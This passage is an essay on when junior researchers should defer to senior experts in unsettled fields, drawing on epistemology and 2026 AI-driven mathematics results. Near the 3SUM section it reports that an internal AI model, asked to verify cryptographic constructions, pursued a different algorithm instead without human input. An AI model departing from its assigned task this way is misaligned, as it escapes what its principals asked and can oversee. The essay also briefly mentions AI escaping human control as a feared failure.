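# When to defer to senior researchers in a young field without a settled consensus

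## What deference is and what makes an expert worth deferring to

In the theory of knowledge, deference means adopting someone's view, or moving towards it, because they hold it and not because one has followed their reasons. Everyone has to defer sometimes. A patient who takes a pill on a doctor's advice defers to the doctor, and a physicist who uses a theorem without working through the proof defers to mathematicians. Knowing when to defer is harder in a young field, where the most experienced people disagree about basic matters.

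A newcomer learns more from an expert's verdict when other people can check the reasons for it. If a mathematics professor says a newcomer's argument is wrong, the professor can usually point to the line where it fails, and another specialist or a proof-checking program can examine that line. A senior AI safety researcher who says the same of an idea for making advanced AI systems safe may well be right. But the verdict may rest on a hunch about machines that nobody has built yet, and an equally senior colleague may think the idea is the best in years.

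What people defer about also matters. A researcher can defer about what to believe, such as whether an argument is sound, or about what to work on, which philosophers of science call pursuit. An idea can be worth pursuing even if it isn't the likeliest to be true. A long shot can merit a year's work if few others are trying it and success would matter a great deal. A whole community can also defer to its senior members about which ideas deserve a hearing, meaning a seminar slot, a referee's time or a reply. Someone can defer on one of these questions without deferring on the others. A student may take the problem her adviser suggests while privately thinking the adviser's theory is false. A referee may think a paper's conclusion is probably mistaken and still want it published, since a hearing takes little effort and refusing one can hide an error for years. Most of the philosophical writing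 on experts concerns belief.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

A newcomer who has decided that someone knows better than she does still has to decide how to treat that person's word. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave a strong answer in a 2012 book, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, sets out the central conditions. An authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons on the matter, which Zagzebski calls preemption. The reason is also independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, she would have had just as much reason to believe the opposite. She is justified in deferring this way if she carefully judges that beliefs she takes from the authority will survive her later reflection better than beliefs she works out alone, a standard that even a thermometer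 can meet.

A person who defers still has her old reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, repeats Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light who knows that she is late and that a ticket would be expensive. She stops because the law requires it, and does not weigh her lateness in deciding.

The main argument for preemption comes from Raz. Suppose that over some range of questions the newcomer is wrong more often than the authority, and that she has nothing else to go on. If she makes up her own mind each time and then gives the authority's view some extra weight, her error rate falls to the authority's where the weight leads her to adopt the authority's view. Where she keeps her own view, her error rate stays as bad as it was. She reaches the authority's level throughout only if she follows the authority every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment with coloured lights.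 When a green light flashes 75% of the time, rats bet on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green in about 75% of the trials, which makes them right in only 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 plus 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey rejects the theory and the argument. She imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, whom she regards as an authority on morals, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces her other reasons, she has nothing left to weigh against it, and believing him becomes rational. Zagzebski had replied to similar objections that an outrageous claim can destroy one's belief that the speaker is an authority, as it would if a doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour. But recognizing a claim as outrageous already involves weighing it against everything else one knows. The same problem arises when two authorities contradict each other, because a person who may not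 weigh their words has no way to choose between them. As for error rates, the newcomer could match the authority's by treating his word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs her other reasons, without replacing them. She could do better than he does by following him except where she knows he is wrong.

Lackey herself treats the expert as an adviser, much like an expert witness before a jury, whose word is one more piece of evidence. An adviser, unlike an authority, owes the listener the ability to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a passing remark from a competent colleague. The oncologist knows the diagnosis is right but cannot explain it or answer a challenge to it, so she is in no position to assert it as his doctor. Senior researchers are often in the same position when they pass on the received opinion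 of their circle.

Neither account has won general acceptance. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues, in a different objection to Zagzebski, that preemption goes wrong even when the novice and the authority already agree, because a novice with good reasons of her own would have to set them aside. *To preempt or not to preempt* rejects both always adding the authority's view to one's own reasons and always replacing those reasons with it. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties we would still have towards better-informed people if philosophers dropped the idea of preemption.

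In mathematics, a professor's word on a standard theorem is such strong evidence that it makes almost no difference whether a junior researcher weighs it against her own reasons or lets it replace them. The two accounts differ more when the senior person is only somewhat more reliable than the junior, and there Raz's assumption that the junior has no other relevant information is least plausible. Lackey also points out that someone who drops an authority after years of preemptive trust finds that she never gathered any evidence of her own. Preemptive trust would therefore be a poor way to train a future expert. The obvious remedy is to keep two answers to every question: an independent impression, which is what one would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, and an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what other people think.

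### How a novice can judge an expert

All of this assumes that the newcomer can tell who the experts are. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered the hard case of a novice who hears two specialists contradict each other and cannot settle the matter herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the specialists' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including their degrees and posts), their interests and biases, and their track records.

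A novice can rarely check an expert's premises, so she mostly has to judge the arguments indirectly. If one speaker answers every point and the other never rebuts any, she may infer that the first knows more, even though she cannot judge the answers. Goldman is wary of this inference because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can also sound quick and sure. *Epistemic deference*, a short online note on choosing whom to trust, has a better suggestion for anyone with a little training, which is to check a few randomly chosen steps of the expert's argument thoroughly and use the result to decide how far to trust the rest.

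Counting heads is treacherous, and here Goldman gives a proof. Write H for the claim at issue. The evidence that one expert, X, believes H has a likelihood ratio, the probability that X believes H if H is true divided by the probability that X believes H if H is false. The higher the ratio, the further X's opinion should move the novice. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies this by another ratio:

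P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true. A hundred such followers add nothing to the evidence from X's belief alone. Y's agreement counts only if Y might have caught a mistake that X missed, perhaps by running a separate experiment or by trying hard to find flaws in X's reasons.

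Credentials have the same weakness. A degree or a post certifies, in effect, that established people think the holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. That is very useful when everyone accepts the same basics, but when rival groups dispute them, a credential may only show which group trained the holder.

To show how financial interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can often find out who pays whom, but will find it much harder to spot a bias that a whole discipline shares, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders because everyone's funding depends on it.

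The remaining evidence is an expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best kind. A novice can judge a track record without already having the expertise, because some claims that only experts can assess when they are made become easy for anyone to check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a repaired car starts. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, a novice can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or vouch for.

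*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether assessing the experts will reliably give a novice a better-justified opinion. The objection has some force against Goldman's pure novice, who must stay a novice. A junior researcher is better placed because she can follow part of the argument now and more of it next year, and she has time to see how some of the predictions turn out. For that, she needs a field in which predictions are confirmed or refuted within a few years.

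### What experience teaches

Experts often cannot give their full reasons, because much of what they know comes to them as intuition. In 2009 two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, tried to work out when such intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied how fire commanders and nurses get things right. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

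Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, and when researchers pressed them for the signs they relied on, they named a few that were missing from the medical literature. Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition. The experts whom Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein blame the task, which they think is impossible, more than the people. An earlier review they cite lists mathematicians, chess masters and livestock judges among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly despite experience. When Larrick and Feiler surveyed the research in *Expertise in Decision Making*, psychologists broadly agreed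 that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Confidence is a poor guide for choosing a mentor, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, whether or not it is any good. Experts are also usually skilled at some tasks in their field and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable and weak at spotting fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily see where the skill stops. The same must be true of AI researchers. Someone who has trained hundreds of models has had quick, clear feedback about why training runs fail, but none about whether a safety method will work on a system far more capable than any that exists.

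Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them and made his predictions come true. Senior researchers who control jobs and funding face a milder version of this risk. If they reject an idea, it may go undeveloped, and ten years later its lack of results can look like evidence that they were right.

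These conditions apply to intuition. When a senior researcher gives an argument that the newcomer can follow and check, the newcomer can judge it on its merits, and the researcher's years of feedback hardly matter.

### Core, frontier and the period before a paradigm

Some fields have good feedback and shared standards, and others do not yet. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, gives the best-known account of the difference. A mature science has a paradigm, an achievement such as Newton's *Principia* from which its practitioners learn which questions to ask and which methods are legitimate. Before a field has a paradigm, several schools compete. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton, when each school had its own theory and none was generally accepted. Researchers in such a pre-paradigmatic field keep arguing over fundamentals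 and struggle to agree even on what would count as progress. Each school may still have something like its own paradigm, with its own founders and idea of good work. A senior member's judgement can therefore look as authoritative as a physicist's to others in the school, even though hardly anyone outside it feels bound by that judgement.

Kuhn contrasts whole fields, while the sociologist Stephen Cole, in *Making Science*, divides each field into a core and a frontier. The core is the small body of work that nearly all specialists accept as true and important. The frontier is everything still under evaluation, and only a handful of each year's thousands of contributions move into the core. Cole argued that scientists have no set of rules for certifying a finding at the frontier, so social factors, including the intellectual authority of its supporters, partly influence whether it enters the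 core. If a senior researcher's standing helped to produce a consensus, that consensus is not independent support for what the researcher says.

The measurements mostly support the idea that disciplines differ. In *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016) analysed the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles from eight disciplines, published between 1991 and 2011. They reasoned that people who agree on questions and methods will keep using the same words, so they measured how concentrated each discipline's vocabulary was in a few terms. Physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology scored higher than the social sciences, and sociology and political science scored lowest. On a related measure of how stable the most-used words were over time, physics ranked first, mathematics ranked third, and economics ranked above biology.

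Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, examined nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines for other signs of consensus, such as shorter articles, newer references and more overlap between reference lists. On most of these measures the biological sciences fell between the physical and the social sciences, which suggests that consensus changes gradually across fields. In the 1980s, Cole had concluded, partly from how far reviewers agreed on grant applications, that physics has a bigger core than the social sciences but that consensus at the frontier is equally low everywhere. Fanelli and Glänzel attribute such conflicting findings largely to small and narrow samples, and they drew their own papers from the first issues of 2012 to capture the frontier. But article length and word counts are distant proxies for whether specialists agree that a particular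 new claim is true. Fields clearly have cores of very different sizes, but how much they differ at the frontier is less certain. A mathematician's guess about which conjecture is worth five years' work may be no more reliable than a sociologist's guess about a research programme.

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act on goals their developers never intended. A handful of writers took up the subject around 2000, and it became an established line of work within machine learning only in the mid-2010s, so even its founders have had barely 25 years to be proved right or wrong. Researchers in the field commonly call it pre-paradigmatic, mainly meaning that they have not agreed on what good work looks like. Some expect their successors to discard most of what the field now produces. This is partly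 because nobody can safely stage the failure many of them fear most, in which a system far more capable than today's escapes human control. Experiments on present models bear on that failure only through extrapolation, which is itself disputed.

Senior safety researchers still have expertise. Much of the daily work in AI safety draws on the core of older disciplines, so an experienced person who says "your statistics are wrong" deserves nearly as much deference there as in any other field. Goldman also separates the primary questions a field exists to answer from secondary questions about what evidence and arguments there are and what leading researchers make of them. A person can be an authority on the secondary questions alone. A senior researcher who cannot say whether a safety method will work may still know who tried something like it before and why they gave up, which is a good reason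 for a newcomer to ask.

### The same verdict at two strengths

Some invented numbers make the contrast concrete. A senior person tells a newcomer that her claim is wrong, and before the verdict the odds that it is wrong are even, 1 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the mathematics professor rejects 99% of the wrong claims she hears and 1% of the right ones. Her rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 99, so if the claim was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, she is 99% likely to be right. Suppose the AI safety researcher rejects 60% of the wrong ideas he hears and 40% of the right ones. His rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so from the same starting odds he is 60% likely to be right.

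Suppose each newcomer has an objection of her own, with evidence that favours her claim 4 to 1. The odds that the professor is right fall from 99 to 1 to 24.75 to 1, which is still a probability of about 96%. The odds that the safety researcher is right fall from 1.5 to 1 to 0.375 to 1, or about 27%, so the newcomer who disagrees with him is now more likely to be right. It would take four independent verdicts as good as his to outweigh her objection, and twelve to match the professor's one. If the other eleven people took their opinion from him, all twelve verdicts together would still be worth only 1.5 to 1.

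The multiplication assumes that the verdict and the objection are independent evidence, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning about one gives no further information about the other. This assumption often fails. If the safety researcher had already heard the objection and found a flaw in it, his verdict reflects that, and the newcomer should not count the objection again at full strength. She may also be overrating it. If the objection is worth only 1.2 to 1, he is about 56% likely to be right. Even odds are also a generous starting point for a new idea in any field. If nine in ten such ideas are wrong, the odds before anyone comments are 9 to 1 that he is right, and after his verdict and her full 4-to-1 objection he is still about 77% likely to be right.

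## What a mathematics professor's word rests on

A mathematics professor's word on a proved theorem carries weight because other people can check the proof. But professors also tell students things that no one has proved yet, such as that nobody will find a faster method for some problem or that a famous question will stay open for decades. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced results that tested several such claims within a few weeks.

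### A theorem that almost nobody had read

The classification of finite simple groups is a hard test of trust in a proved theorem, because the proof is so long. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A simple group does not break up into smaller ones (formally, its only normal subgroups are the trivial one and itself), so simple groups are to finite groups roughly what primes are to whole numbers. Testa (2026) lists the finite simple groups in a few lines of lecture slides: cyclic groups of prime order, alternating groups, groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The hard part is proving that this list is complete.

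More than 100 authors wrote that argument, in hundreds of journal articles. In 2015 Scientific American put its length at about 15,000 pages, though some people say it is closer to 10,000. Almost no one had read all of it. Mathematicians who used the theorem relied on the specialists, and most specialists relied on one another for the parts they had not worked on. Remmert and Waldecker's history of the project, *Big mathematics*, therefore treats trust and consensus as part of the story of how mathematicians obtained the result.

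Trust in the specialists did fail once. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, and in December 1985 he presented it to general readers in Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. According to Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups*, he had been misinformed about the quasithin groups, a large case that nobody had finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually proved that case in 1,221 pages, and Aschbacher announced the completed proof in 2004. For two decades, people who took Gorenstein's announcement at face value believed a true theorem but were wrong to think it had been proved. Aschbacher acknowledged in 2004 that the experts had known about the gap by the mid-1990s, and that he had often still called the classification a theorem. A student at that time would have learned more by asking him where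 to read the quasithin case than by asking whether the theorem was true.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, thought that mathematicians had come to depend too much on their elders, and explained why in a 2019 Vice interview, *Um teórico de números teme que toda a matemática já publicada esteja errada*. A new proof may cite twenty papers, one of which may contain a thousand pages of dense reasoning. If a respected senior mathematician has already relied on that paper, others assume it is right without checking it. Some papers even cite unpublished work. Buzzard believed that no one, living or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had accepted since the 1990s. He thought there was a small but nonzero chance that some of the subject's major results had unsound foundations.

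Proof assistants made it possible to check a proof mechanically. Someone rewrites the proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. The rewriting is the laborious part. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that authors writing for human readers skip obvious steps and build on centuries of published work, whereas Lean needs every step, and only a tiny fraction of earlier mathematics exists in a form it can use.

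On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that it had a computer-checked version of the whole classification. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished the job in 24 days. In August, *FormaTheoria* (2026) had described another project working towards the same goal. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, describes how the company did a similar job, formalizing a 7,654-page online reference work called the Stacks Project. The staff imposed a loose hierarchy, and the agents found tasks for themselves that they could do in parallel. The result was about 16 million lines of checked code.

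The agents working on the classification found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Since the finished version passed the check, the agents must have repaired or avoided every error they met. Small slips are normal in mathematical papers, and Scientific American reports that the systems of another company, Math, Inc., can detect and correct them. Mathematicians who trusted the group theorists were therefore right about the theorem and mostly right about the argument, though not about every printed line. But anyone who had tried to formalize the proof in 1990 would have run into a gap that took two leading specialists 1,221 pages to fill.

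Fermat's Last Theorem, which number theorists had not doubted, also passed formal checking. In 2026, dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents proved it in Lean in 11 days, proving some 30,000 smaller theorems on the way. Buzzard held a five-year grant to do the same job by hand. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*, he said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalization can now do.

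These two theorems have been tested more than most, though. Mathematicians have used the classification so widely that a missing group would probably have caused a contradiction somewhere, and people who formalize proofs tend to start with the famous ones. A lemma in an old paper that few people have read has had no such testing. If a professor says such a lemma is "in the literature", a student has good reason to check it.

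### What a computer check leaves for experts to judge

A proof assistant checks the steps from the definitions to the conclusion, but people still have to confirm that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend. In the classification of finite simple groups, the danger is in the list of known groups. If someone defined "group of Lie type" so broadly that it included groups that don't belong, the theorem would become easier to prove and the code would still pass. The opposite mistake is harmless, because if the list left out a real simple group, the theorem would be false and no proof of it could pass. To rule out an overly broad definition, a specialist has to read the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof.

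In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, along with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A student who wanted to learn why the theorem is true therefore could not assume that the paper described the argument the computer had checked.

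A committee of five physicists was more open about this issue when it assessed OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is logically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean code addressed the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Their authority covers the match between the code and the problem, which other physicists can also check because the committee has published the code.

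### A proof that others could not follow

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that share no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, each counted once. Usually r is larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so r is 210. There are exceptions, such as 1 + 8 = 9, where r is only 6. The conjecture is that serious exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any exponent above 1, however close, only finitely many triples have a c greater than r raised to that exponent.

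In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four long papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture with a theory of his own, inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Few specialists could follow them. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the papers with him and concluded that his argument had a gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third paper. Very roughly, Mochizuki compares quantities measured on several copies of the real number line. Scholze and Stix argued that when the copies are matched up consistently, the inequality that is supposed to yield the conjecture becomes empty. Mochizuki answered that they had oversimplified his theory and that their objection did not apply to it.

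Scholze was 30 at the time, nearly twenty years younger than Mochizuki, but he received the Fields Medal that summer, and his reputation must have helped the objection get a hearing. Still, he and Stix did not ask anyone to take their word for it. Other number theorists could turn to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper and ask Mochizuki's supporters for the missing reason. Most of those who formed a view found the answers unconvincing. Peter Woit, a Columbia mathematician who has followed the dispute on his blog, writes in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that mathematicians have lost interest, apart from a small circle based in Kyoto and Nottingham. A journal published Mochizuki's papers in 2021, but this changed few minds.

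Mochizuki has not conceded. The mathematician Kirti Joshi offers a separate proof inspired by his work, and *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, also by Woit, notes that Mochizuki has denounced a report on the controversy by a writer named Boyd. In his reply to Boyd, Mochizuki (2025) called formalizing the theory in Lean an important goal. The following April, *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gave a preliminary progress report, including skeletal Lean code for the step that leads to 3.12. The code sets out the structure of the argument without the full proof. If he and his colleagues completed the code, it passed Lean's check, and its definitions were right, they would win the argument regardless of what anyone thought of them. As of that report they had not done so. The conjecture remains open, and even a student whose adviser belongs to the Kyoto circle should treat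 it that way.

Group theorists had also asked outsiders to accept an enormous proof that few people understood. But there were over a hundred of them, and when they found a missing case, two of them wrote it out and published it. Mochizuki's supporters have had years to explain one step to other number theorists and have not managed it.

### Two hypotheses that failed

Some of what professors teach is a working assumption. For many years, for example, computer scientists assumed that nobody could do much better than the textbook methods for two well-known problems.

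One of them is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. For −7, −3, 2, 5, 10 the answer is yes, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches inwards from both ends for a pair that cancels it. Each search takes about n steps, so all n searches take about n² steps. The other problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, such as towns on a road map. One textbook method tries each town in turn as a stopover and checks, for every pair of towns, whether going through it shortens the trip. For n towns, that takes about n³ steps.

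Specialists had found slightly faster methods, but none that lowered the exponent. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could run in n^1.99 steps, or in n raised to any other fixed power below 2. The shortest paths hypothesis was the same claim for powers below 3. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths, when the numbers are whole and not astronomically large.

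The gain has no practical use so far. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n². To halve the number of steps, the list would need 2^1250 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These figures also leave out constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous, although they expect others to improve the exponents. A theorist who believed the hypotheses was wrong, but a programmer who took a professor's word that it was pointless to wait for a faster method lost nothing by it.

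Specialists had believed both hypotheses firmly enough to teach them to students as standard assumptions and to build a large literature on them. MIT's *6.890 Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014), for example, included a lecture on problems that are hard if 3SUM is. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe a third problem, All-Edges Sparse Triangle, which is to decide, for every link in a network, whether it forms one side of a triangle. A fast enough method for it would give faster methods for both 3SUM and shortest paths, and many specialists came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in their field. Still, nobody presented the hypotheses as theorems. Vassilevska Williams had written about this area in a column for unsolved problems, *Some Open Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity*, and she and Alman now remark that "the hypotheses were made to be tested".

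The specialists had three main kinds of evidence. First, decades of effort had improved the running times only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Second, researchers had proved that dozens of problems were linked to 3SUM or to shortest paths, so that a breakthrough on any one of them would have been a breakthrough on all. This counted as evidence because people working on geometry, networks and text had all failed to find one. Third, researchers had proved that the textbook exponent is the best possible for certain restricted kinds of method. For instance, a method for 3SUM that uses only tests on three numbers at a time needs about n² tests.

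There were also warning signs. In a 2014 blog post titled *The 3SUM Assumption Is Wrong*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton discussed a new proof that about n^1.5 comparisons are enough to settle 3SUM. The proof did not yet give a faster algorithm, because it counted only the comparisons and not the work of deciding which ones to make. Other researchers later brought the number of comparisons down almost to n, which suggested that 3SUM was not slow because of the comparisons needed to get enough information about the numbers.

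The new algorithm depends on translations of 3SUM and shortest paths into triangle problems, which specialists originally worked out to show that problems are hard. With slight changes, these translations produce networks with two large groups of points and a much smaller group in the middle. To count the triangles through a pair of outer points, one counts the middle points linked to both. Each count is one entry in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Don Coppersmith published a fast way to multiply such tables in 1982, but it computes every entry, which already takes about n² steps, and the triangle problem requires only a small share of the entries. His method splits the multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones, and the new algorithm skips the branches that the wanted entries don't depend on. Together, the wanted entries could have depended on nearly every branch,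 but the proof shows that they share enough branches to bring the total below n² steps.

Everything the algorithm needed was already in print. The tree comes from an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, and most of the translations date from 2010 to 2020. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same kind of approach with better-known identities, but it had not worked. An internal Anthropic model found a version that works, in a session with no human input, after an employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. It developed the algorithm instead. Anthropic sent the result to the two theorists in September 2026, and they simplified and strengthened it.

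Vassilevska Williams had done as much as anyone to build the theory that rested on these hypotheses. She gave them up because of an argument from an AI model, which she and Alman could go through step by step. The model's standing in the field was not a factor. After they wrote the paper, Anthropic also had a model check the main results in Lean.

The old evidence was weaker than it looked because the failed attempts were not independent. As Alman and Vassilevska Williams recall, fast matrix multiplication seemed useful only for dense problems, and these problems require a sparse set of answers, so it seemed plausible that no technique could do better. If fifty teams give up on an approach for the same reason, their failures count for little more than one, much as Goldman's hundred followers add nothing to their leader's opinion. A student can't easily see this from outside, but she can ask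 a professor which methods people have tried and whether anyone has had a reason to doubt the usual explanation for their failure.

On 26 October OpenAI also released a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which Hindustan Times describes as long assumed to be true. The hypothesis implied that the time needed to solve satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that meet a list of conditions, must grow exponentially with n. Three weeks earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had explained that satisfiability looked different from 3SUM and shortest paths because researchers had long known fast methods for those two problems in certain idealized models of computing, but knew of none for satisfiability. Anyone who treated such methods as a warning sign would have rated the exponential time hypothesis as one of the safer hypotheses. On 25 October, Fortnow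 and Gasarch had asked on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, when it is plausible that a result is optimal.

The theorems that link the problems all still hold. A faster way to tell whether three of n points lie on a line would still give a faster method for 3SUM. But the reason to think no such method for the points exists is gone, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams now list that question as open. In September 2026 a student might have heard a professor state the theorem and the hypothesis in the same lecture with much the same confidence, but she would have been right to defer only on the theorem.

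### How near is a proof of P ≠ NP?

The most famous open question in computer science is whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. For example, checking a completed sudoku is easy, but filling in a large one seems much harder. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but nobody had proved it as of early December 2026.

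Two well-known complexity theorists disagree about how soon the P versus NP problem will be resolved. On 25 November 2026, after a run of AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far away. Lance Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) had already considered whether an AI-generated proof was near. In December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow wrote that he saw no good approach and stood by his old prediction that "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." They agree about the answer and know the same literature. A student can't defer to both on the timing, and neither has an argument for his prediction that she could check like a proof.

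Earlier forecasts about this problem give little reason for confidence. In the 1970s Michael Sipser, then a graduate student, bet Len Adleman an ounce of gold that somebody would solve it by the end of the century. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) reports that he paid up. In the 1980s Sipser himself solved a version of the problem for a restricted kind of computation. More beautiful results followed, and people hoped that the full solution might not be far off. Aaronson's optimism also follows a run of striking results. Sipser named a deadline, so everyone could tell when he had lost, but nobody can check a forecast of "not far" in the same way.

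The results of 2026 go well beyond those of the 1980s, however, and they surprised experts. In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't yet write a whole research paper in his area, at least not a correct and good one, but could help an expert who was stuck (quoted in Willison, 2025). By October 2026, his wife, who had worked on a major open problem called the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, was spending nearly all her time trying to understand OpenAI's proof of it, as he describes in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026). She studied the proof with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and several other specialists. Aaronson's 2025 assessment may well have been accurate for the systems of the time, but it would have been a poor guide to the following year.

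Fortnow's main reason is that he sees no good approach. The same kind of reasoning had just failed for 3SUM, where specialists saw no approach although one had been available for years in a combination of published results. There is good reason to expect P ≠ NP to be harder, because refuting the 3SUM hypothesis required finding one faster algorithm, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including those nobody has imagined. But that does not justify near-certainty that no proof will arrive within a few decades, at a time when AI systems are settling old problems every month. Edward Witten was more careful about the mass gap, the part of the Yang–Mills problem that is still open. "At the risk of possibly sounding foolish," he told Mint, "my guess is that it's pretty far off."

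A mathematics professor's authority is therefore strong where any competent person can ask her to justify a step in a proof and get the justification. If a student doubts an unproven hypothesis, the professor can offer only a history of failed attempts to refute it, and the weight of that history depends on how different the attempts were. A forecast deserves still less deference, even when it comes from someone whose theorems the student would accept without reading the proofs. Being able to question a step also doesn't help if nobody does, as happened for years with a flawed argument that John von Neumann published in 1932.

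## A junior critic of a famous proof: Grete Hermann and John von Neumann

John von Neumann was 28 and already a celebrated mathematician when he published *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* in 1932. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how often each result of a measurement will occur. Two atoms prepared in exactly the same way can give different results, and the theory doesn't explain why. Some physicists hoped that each atom had further properties, called hidden variables, that determined its result in advance. Gases were an encouraging precedent, since their pressure comes from the motions of molecules that nobody tracks individually. Von Neumann argued that hidden variables could not underlie the statistics of quantum mechanics.

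Grete Hermann published an objection to von Neumann's proof in 1935. She was nearly three years older than von Neumann and had a doctorate in mathematics under Emmy Noether, but she had no reputation in physics. In 1952 David Bohm produced a working hidden-variable theory. In 1966 John Bell published much the same objection as Hermann, without knowing of hers. People often tell this as the story of a junior critic who was right but was ignored because physicists deferred to a great man.

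### Averages and single results

The disputed assumption concerns averages. For any two quantities R and S, and any group of atoms, von Neumann assumed that

average of (R + S) = average of R + average of S

If one experiment can measure both quantities, this is just arithmetic. But some quantities in quantum mechanics are incompatible, meaning that no experiment can measure them together, so measuring their sum requires a separate experiment. Von Neumann's example was the energy of an electron in an atom, which is the sum of one part that depends on the electron's momentum and another that depends on its position. Physicists find the energy from the frequency of the light the atom gives off, without measuring either part. Quantum mechanics still predicts that the averages add.

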